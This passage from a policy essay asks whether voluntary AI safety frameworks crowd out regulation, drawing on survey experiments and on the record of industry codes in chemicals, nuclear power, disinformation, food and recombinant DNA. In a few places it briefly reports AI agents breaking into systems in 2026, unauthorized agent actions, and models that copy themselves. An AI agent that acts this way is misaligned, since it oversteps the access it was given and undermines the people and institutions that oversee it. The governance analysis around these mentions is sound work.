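This is awkward for the incrementalist defense, which treats wide adoption as a success. If AI politics works the same way, the Seoul commitments may have weakened demand for stronger measures more than Anthropic's policy did, because sixteen companies made the same promise at once.

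However, the finding did not hold up well when Kim and her colleagues tested it again. They published their plans before collecting data, then ran two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, designed to be representative of the US population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste, and some learned that the company supported or opposed a bill to put deposits on bottles. The pledges made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill and didn't make the company more persuasive for or against it.

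In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their strongest crowding out on that issue. Participants read real marketing material about Walmart's efforts, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or a seventh of a standard deviation.

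Two opposing effects seem to explain the small change. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the original test of a whole industry acting together and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points, a result of borderline statistical significance.

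So voluntary efforts probably do little to reduce ordinary voters' support for stronger measures. But the new experiments covered only the general public and did not retest the earlier results for activists and officials. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts help companies lobby regulators, or lead campaigners to target companies instead of laws. In AI, voluntary frameworks are more likely to weaken demand for stronger measures in these ways, since few voters have read a safety framework and much of the argument takes place among officials, company staff and advocacy groups.

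Small effects can also matter in a close vote. *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019) describes a Swiss experiment on a proposal to make companies liable for harm they cause abroad. Support fell when companies took strong voluntary measures. The predicted yes vote in that scenario was between 50% and 55%, so a further drop of a few points could have changed the outcome.

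If a weak pledge lowers support for regulation, exposing its weakness may not restore that support. Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. One group read a neutral text, another read about companies' voluntary work on plastic waste or car emissions, and a third read the same claims followed by an accusation of greenwashing. The accusation made people think the companies' measures were less effective, but only modestly changed their support for new laws. People on the political right were more likely to respond by supporting regulation. Critics who show that an AI company's framework is weak may therefore damage the company's reputation without gaining much support for a law.

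### Experiments on nudges and taxes

A nudge is a policy that steers people while leaving them free to choose, such as enrolling households in a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. Six experiments published in 2019 tested whether such a nudge reduces support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

In the first three rows below, participants imagined being policymakers. Some could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the last three rows, everyone considered both policies, but some decided on the tax first and others on the nudge first.

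| Participants and condition | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 people online, repeating the test | 72% | 63% |
| About 400 people online, energy nudge, tax described as costly | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 people online | 61% | 43% |
| About 320 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
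| About 380 people online | 70% | 60% |

The second and last gaps narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Together, the environmental experiments showed a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly twice the size of the rise that Kim and colleagues found. A nudge toward retirement saving did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. The result for policy graduates is especially relevant to legislators, because more than half of those surveyed had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

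The researchers also found that telling participants the nudge would do little about total emissions raised support for the tax to 72%, compared with 60% among people who considered the nudge first without that information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. METR gave a similar warning in 2023 when it said that frameworks were no substitute for regulation. But a legislator may never see that statement, whereas the study's participants read their warning immediately before deciding.

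The results only partly apply to AI. A carbon tax costs voters money, which gives them a reason to prefer an easier option, but a law on AI testing would cost most voters little directly. Legislators who would have to fight a rich industry, or employees whose shares might lose value, have a stronger reason to prefer the easier option.

In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues suggest that limited attention may be the cause, since people and policymakers who focus on individual behavior have less attention left for systemic reform. The legal scholar Sunstein (2023) maintains that there is no empirical support for the idea that adopting measures to help individuals makes systemic reform less likely. Survey experiments can't settle this, because they measure support for a hypothetical policy, and a government's decision to adopt a real one depends on many other things.

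### The nearest evidence on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether learning about a company's safety framework changes support for AI laws. The closest one concerns harm to AI systems themselves. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working at a company whose largest model, they had come to believe, had subjective experience. Of the 258 members of the public who read that the company had no safeguards against the model suffering, about 60% opposed the project, compared with 34% of the 250 who read nothing about safeguards. Beliefs about safeguards can therefore affect how people view a company's project, but the experiment didn't ask about regulation.

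Surveys offer some clues about how a framework might affect demand for laws. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in the company was no longer significantly linked to support for stronger AI regulation once the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was. Trust may therefore matter mainly because it makes AI seem less dangerous. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country survey, found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

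These are correlations, but they suggest that a framework lowers demand for laws only if it makes AI seem safer. It might instead make AI seem more dangerous. Someone who reads that a company is preparing for models that could help build biological weapons may well become more worried.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found that respondents on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority, and safety to innovation. But respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference either way. Companies may find it easier to offer frameworks as a substitute for law in some countries than in others.

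A survey experiment could test this directly by varying what people read about a framework and then asking whether they support a particular bill. If about 64% supported the bill to begin with, researchers would need roughly 4,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change. They would need fewer than 200 per group to detect a 15-point change like the one in the first nudge experiment. They should also include legislative staff, though it would be hard to recruit enough of them to detect a small effect.

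### Opinion and organized pressure in 2026

Concern about AI was widespread among Americans by late 2026. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

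These figures rule out the idea that frameworks made the public complacent, but frameworks may still have reduced concern. Suppose frameworks had lowered the share of people who think AI is moving too fast by six points, and the summer's break-ins had raised it by ten. Polls would show only a four-point rise. Someone can also be frightened of AI without demanding a particular law, because they think the companies' testing is a reasonable response or care more about rents when voting.

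Organized pressure grew too. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, and cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

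This looks like the last mechanism in the table of audiences, because Anthropic's old promise to pause gave campaigners a standard to hold it to. A company that had never made that promise would have been harder to attack on that point. But the timing also fits the critics' theory. If the promise had kept some people quiet, we would expect them to become louder after Anthropic withdrew it. The break-ins happened between the withdrawal and the statement, so we can't separate their effect from either explanation.

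Employees may face a similar choice between working within a company's rules and pressing for change from outside. A framework gives safety-minded staff a reason to stay, since they can help write and enforce it. But if they stay, campaigners lose people who could describe the company from experience. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged such staff to go, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at the November protest outside its headquarters. Frameworks evidently didn't satisfy everyone inside the companies, but nobody knows how many more would have left without them.

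The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Eleven days later, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. The trial could show legislators that a mandatory wait is practical, or it could make 14 days seem like enough. The bills and campaign demands of 2027 should give some indication of which effect it had, depending on whether they include a ban, the full waiting period or something closer to what Anthropic already does.

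### Whether frameworks displaced work on full safety plans

Some critics make a narrower charge about the AI safety field itself. They argue that companies, funders and advocates worked on frameworks because the task was manageable, when they should have been working out how to keep control of AI far more capable than humans.

A framework would displace staff time if, after a company adopted it, researchers moved from working on a full safety plan to running threshold tests and nobody replaced them. The closest evidence is Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic's focus on model weights came at the expense of smaller security improvements. This suggests that a framework can redirect effort, but the neglected work he describes was ordinary security, not a full safety plan.

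The charge also depends on there being a fixed pool of people for safety work. But the dozens of technical staff whom Anthropic moved to safety and security work came mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models, according to Nolan. A company can evidently expand its safety work by moving people who build models, so Anthropic could probably have put more people on both frameworks and longer-term plans earlier if it had been willing to build models more slowly.

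The evidence on funding is thinner. METR's $71 million in commitments shows that donors were willing to pay for testing and evaluation, but not that this work displaced work on full safety plans. To show that, a critic would need evidence that donors turned down work on such plans in order to fund testing and evaluation, preferably including the donors' written reasons.

The most telling evidence about public demands is Amodei's admission that he and other safety advocates had settled for modest laws, though he didn't say voluntary frameworks were the reason. Other groups, such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, kept asking for stronger measures.

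Many companies had no framework to distract them until 2025, but they didn't produce full safety plans either. This rough comparison suggests that frameworks aren't the main reason such plans are missing. It isn't decisive, because companies that were slow to adopt a framework may also have cared less about safety.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework that December and dissolved the team the following May. This sequence fits the theory that voluntary frameworks displace more ambitious safety work. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to products. If he was right, OpenAI's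 commercial work did more than the framework to displace the team's research.

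## How voluntary codes in other industries fared when they promised to tighten

Defenders of responsible scaling policies called them first versions. In response, Siméon Campos asked in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) for an example from any industry of a code that became more ambitious within five years. Karnofsky replied that industry-wide standards often take years to revise, but that individual companies usually update their own policies faster.

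Other industries have been writing voluntary codes for decades. Some codes tightened quickly, another took more than a decade, and another never tightened. A further set of rules began strict and became looser. A code can tighten on paper without changing what companies do, so the measured results matter as much as the revisions.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans were already losing confidence in chemical companies, and the share who viewed the industry favorably in polls fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another. At the end of the decade, the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

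The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy the rule on "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member when King and Lenox wrote.

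The effect of a code like this is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join. A useful code can look harmful if companies with poor records join to repair their image, while a useless one can look helpful if it mostly attracts companies that already meet its rules.

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that US law required 3,606 chemical plants to report between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members of the voluntary program were dirtier, larger and better known than other companies in their sectors. After the program began, companies outside it sped up their yearly emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members sped theirs up by only about 2.

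King and Lenox did not conclude that membership made companies worse. When they measured performance against the rest of each sector and allowed for lasting differences between companies, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. But none of the tests showed members improving faster than non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the fact that companies choose whether to join. They looked for something that would push a company to join the program without affecting the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, including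 its plant in Louisiana. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to pollute less in Louisiana, so any change there that goes with the extra likelihood of joining can be attributed to the program.

Using this method on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled about four years of progress at that rate. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, Dow learned a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, although the researchers ran statistical checks for such problems.

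The program did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates show fewer accidents.

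An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company. That may be why the same code could reduce explosions but not pollution. AI frameworks could easily follow the same pattern, because a company has strong reasons to prevent the theft of its model weights and weaker ones to prevent harm that falls mostly on strangers.

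#### Thirteen years to outside certification

In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, tested the program's openness by calling 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

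In June 2002, about 13 years after the program began, the association approved a basic check: certification by outside auditors. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round.

Outside pressure helped bring about the reform. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role. When the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, covered their findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the code's defenders cited the new security program and its outside verification. Congress was also considering a chemical security law after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Li and colleagues add that US regulation had caught up with the code by 2002, so membership no longer distinguished a company much.

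Certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member plants with others before and after the certification requirement, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no statistically discernible effect on accidents. Accidents may have had less room to fall because the early gains had already happened or the rest of the industry had caught up.

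The most likely reason for the result on emissions is that auditors certified management systems. A company could pass by showing that it had procedures for setting and reviewing goals, without meeting any particular limit on pollution. AI frameworks also consist largely of procedures, so an audit that only confirmed a company had followed its framework might have just as little effect.

Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, still benefited from it. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that they received fewer planned government safety inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, and less after the industry created the code. Responsible Care worked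 for the industry by protecting its reputation, but that protection also gave each company less reason to worry about the others.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, accredits training programs and shares lessons from equipment failures. Every utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. By 1985, INPO had more than 400 employees and a yearly budget of $44 million.

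INPO gave the utilities strong reasons to listen. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed meeting each year at which INPO shows their chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst. King and Lenox report that INPO has also twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

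The utilities also believed that another accident anywhere could ruin all of them. INPO's founding chairman said that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and the political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from the remark. Rees judged INPO's self-regulation a surprising success, but he thought it worked partly because the regulator, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", stood behind it.

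The best available numbers concern unplanned shutdowns. Most of these begin with a scram, in which control rods drop into the reactor to stop the reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied 5,349 operating runs at 47 plants. The average run between shutdowns of any kind rose from 26.1 days in the late 1970s to 53.3 days between 1986 and 1991.

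That comparison is too simple, because the risk of a shutdown depends on when a plant last refueled and how long it was closed for repairs. After adjusting for such factors, David and colleagues still found a substantial drop in risk. Most of the drop came after 1985, at plants that had been among the riskiest before the accident. Most other plants showed no significant improvement. This fits the idea that INPO put pressure on the worst performers, though some of those plants may just have had bad luck in the 1970s.

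Nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every utility joined, not just the safer ones, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules and inspections in the same years. Both INPO and the regulator were pushing for better operator training, for example, when the number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 to 71 in less than a decade.

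The offshore oil industry, by contrast, got its standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also its main lobbyist. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that these standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The institute had also resisted a government plan to make companies show that they had a complete safety management system. It had technical knowledge, but it also had reasons to keep the standards low.

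### The EU's disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the European Union's first code on disinformation in October 2018. They promised to make political advertising more transparent, close fake accounts and cut off advertising money to people who spread falsehoods. The companies reported on their own progress, and nobody could fine them for falling short.

The European Commission assessed the code in 2020 and found uneven compliance, vague definitions and too little data to judge the results. That December, it proposed the Digital Services Act, which would give the Commission power over the largest platforms. A much more detailed code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures. The rewrite took less than four years, so it is an example of what Campos asked for, at least on paper.

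As enforcement approached, some companies left the EU's disinformation code or declined parts of it. Twitter left in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not add the fact-checks the code envisaged to its search results or YouTube. That July, the code became part of the Digital Services Act's system, which brought independent audits of the commitments companies had kept. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue for breaches of its own requirements, and it still applied to Twitter, now called X, after the company left the code. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included a poor advertising archive and too little data access for researchers.

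Nobody has reliably estimated whether the EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation reduced disinformation. Most of the biggest platforms joined at the start, which left few similar platforms to compare them with, and the amount of false material also depends on elections and wars. A 2023 pilot study compared six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, but it had no figures from before the code began, so it couldn't show what the code had changed.

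### Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In March 2011, the British government invited food and alcohol companies to sign pledges on issues such as salt, calorie labels and the strength of drinks. Companies chose their pledges, wrote their own plans and reported their own progress. Ministers presented the pledges as a faster and cheaper alternative to regulation, so companies had little reason to fear a law if they did badly.

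Cécile Knai and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine evaluated the deal by reading the companies' plans and progress reports. They checked whether each action was new, since a company can pledge something it already planned to do. Many of the actions on food and alcohol appeared to have been under way already. The pledges also relied more on giving people information than on measures with better evidence behind them, such as raising prices or restricting marketing.

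Salt provides the clearest measurement, because an earlier voluntary program had been trying to reduce it since 2003. The Food Standards Agency, a government body independent of the industry, had set targets for dozens of types of food and tightened them in 2009. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) compared the trends before and after the program changed in 2011. Men's average daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year before the change and 0.11 grams a year after it. For women, the decline slowed from 0.12 to 0.07 grams a year. The paper estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke by 2018.

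Some slowing might have happened anyway, since manufacturers had probably made the easiest cuts first. But both programs were voluntary, and the one in which an independent body set and tightened the targets did better.

The deal faded after the 2015 election without becoming much stricter. In March 2016, the government announced a tax on sugary drinks, to begin two years later. According to the Treasury, more than half of manufacturers had cut the sugar in their drinks by the time the tax took effect.

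### Recombinant DNA, where the rules started strict

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off certain experiments. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

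The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scientists' recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the rest by danger, with four levels of laboratory containment. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The rules bound anyone with NIH funding, while private companies complied voluntarily. Losing a grant was a serious penalty for a biologist. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval.

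The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years. By then, scientists had studied the danger directly. In one set of experiments, NIH researchers working under the strictest containment put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

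The historian Susan Wright has argued that professional and commercial interests drove much of this loosening. American scientists feared falling behind rivals abroad, companies saw large profits, and key meetings focused more on whether modified bacteria could cause an epidemic than on the risks to laboratory workers. She may be right about the motives, but the NIH could also cite relevant experiments. In 1978 it also strengthened one part of the system by requiring local safety committees to include members from outside the institution.

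This loosening happened mostly because researchers had found evidence that some of the old precautions were unnecessary. Anthropic made a similar argument when it loosened its rule on models that copy themselves, but it had no comparable experiment to support it.

### The conditions that went with tightening

| Code | Outside inspection | Penalties | Shared exposure to one member's accident | Credible threat of law | What happened |
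|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None at first; compulsory auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, on paper | High after Bhopal | Moderate, higher around 2002 | Tightened after 13 years; fewer accidents early on, no cut in pollution |
| INPO | Regular visits by the industry's own institute | Ranking before peers, referral to the regulator | Very high | Very high; the regulator could already close plants | Tightened within a few years; fewer unplanned shutdowns |
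| EU disinformation code | Little until audits under the Digital Services Act | None until the Act | Low | High from 2020 | Stricter text in under four years; some companies then left or dropped commitments |
| Responsibility Deal | None | None | Low | Low | Never tightened much; salt reduction slowed |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Local committees, with NIH review of riskier work | Loss of federal funding | High | High in 1976 and 1977 | Started strict, then loosened with evidence |

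Every code that tightened faced a credible threat of legislation, as did the recombinant DNA guidelines, which were strict from the start. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT. The Responsibility Deal faced the weakest threat and tightened least.

A shared reputation seems to matter more for starting a code than for improving it. Jennifer Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that they emerged in industries the public saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. Chemical companies and nuclear utilities were both seen this way. But a trade association can protect a shared reputation by improving its members' image, which costs less than improving their plants.

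Inspection did little for Responsible Care, where auditors checked procedures and had little power over members that passed. It probably helped more at INPO, which judged how well plants ran and could bring in a regulator. Similarly, a 2013 review by Bryden and colleagues of voluntary agreements between governments and businesses found that the most effective ones had clear targets and real consequences for companies that stayed out or failed to comply.

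The European case adds a condition missing from the table, namely how easily a member can leave. Twitter could leave the disinformation code and keep operating in Europe. A nuclear utility needed a license to run its plant, so leaving INPO would not have freed it from the regulator. If a government makes voluntary promises enforceable but lets companies withdraw them, it may end up with fewer promises.

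Five cases can't show which of these conditions causes a code to tighten, because INPO had all of them at once and the cases aren't a random sample. They are better evidence of what isn't enough. Responsible Care followed a frightening accident, included nearly every large company in the industry and eventually used outside auditors, but it still failed to reduce pollution.

### How AI companies compare

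AI companies now have more outside inspection than chemical companies had in the 1990s. METR's evaluators at Anthropic can look at the company's risks as well as its paperwork, so they are more like INPO's inspectors than Responsible Care's auditors. But there are six of them, while INPO had 400 employees. INPO's staff also worked to a common standard, so they could tell the head of a utility that its plant was among the worst in the country. No evaluator publishes or privately circulates a comparable ranking based on inside access to every leading AI company.

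Penalties are still weak, apart from the European fines described earlier, and a company can usually avoid breaking a voluntary rule by rewriting it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause unilaterally. An AI company also has no operating license to lose, so it resembles Twitter in 2023 more than a nuclear utility.

AI companies have become more exposed to each other's accidents. The break-in by OpenAI's agents led Anthropic to pause some of its own work, and European officials are preparing to investigate both companies. But an AI company may also gain from a rival's accident if customers switch to its models. Whether the leading companies come to see an accident at one as a threat to them all probably depends on how governments respond to the next serious incident. If regulators restrict only the company responsible, its rivals will have less reason to police it.

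The threat of law is stronger than it was in 2023, but a company can respond by lobbying for a weak law. The oil industry shows the danger of letting the same organization set standards and lobby. Each AI company currently does both, writing its own framework and trying to influence legislation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

There are far fewer leading AI companies than chemical companies, which should make cooperation easier. INPO also benefited from small numbers, since only 26 utilities had nuclear plants in the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Regulation limited competition between those utilities, so one lost little by sending engineers to help another that was struggling. But an AI company that did the same might give away its most valuable secrets. Antitrust law can also make it risky for competitors to punish one another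 or agree to slow down.

The small number of companies also makes the results harder to measure. Researchers could study Responsible Care because thousands of plants had to report their emissions, whether or not their owners had joined. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. In AI, a handful of companies decide for themselves which incidents to disclose in detail. Counts of unplanned scrams were useful to nuclear engineers because scrams were frequent and everyone counted them the same way. AI companies could count unauthorized actions by their agents per thousand test runs, but they would need common definitions and someone to check the figures.

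AI also changes much faster than the industries that wrote these codes. The EU's rewrite, one of the quickest, took 44 months. If the length of task that AI can handle doubled every 3.6 months over that period, it would grow about 4,800-fold. The trend may well slow, but even a much slower one would leave a four-year revision badly out of date. Karnofsky was right that AI companies can revise their policies faster. Anthropic has done so many times, though it also loosened some of the most important rules.

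Most of the improvement in other industries also came after people had been hurt or badly frightened. In the 1950s, there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year. By 1991, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission, there were four or five, although airlines were flying ten to twenty times as much. The accident rate per flight had fallen by more than 95%, but this took over 30 years and many crashes. The US Navy, which could simply order changes, acted much faster, but only after it lost the submarine Thresher and 129 people in 1963. It set up a new safety system within 54 days and has not lost a submarine certified under that system.

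Three Mile Island was an unusually lucky warning because it melted part of a reactor core without causing a large loss of life. AI companies may get similar warnings, and the break-ins of 2026 might be among them, but they can't count on the first catastrophe being small enough to learn from.

Recombinant DNA research is the best precedent for acting before anyone is hurt, and its rules developed in the opposite order from the one incrementalists propose. Scientists stopped the most worrying experiments, restarted under strict rules and relaxed them once they had evidence. This was easier in 1975, when few laboratories could do the work, they depended on government grants and the delay cost them little money. AI companies would lose far more by stopping, and nobody has an AI equivalent of testing the danger by exposing a few mice to the bacteria. But for a harm that allows no second attempt,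 starting strict has a clear advantage, because a mistaken rule only causes some delay.
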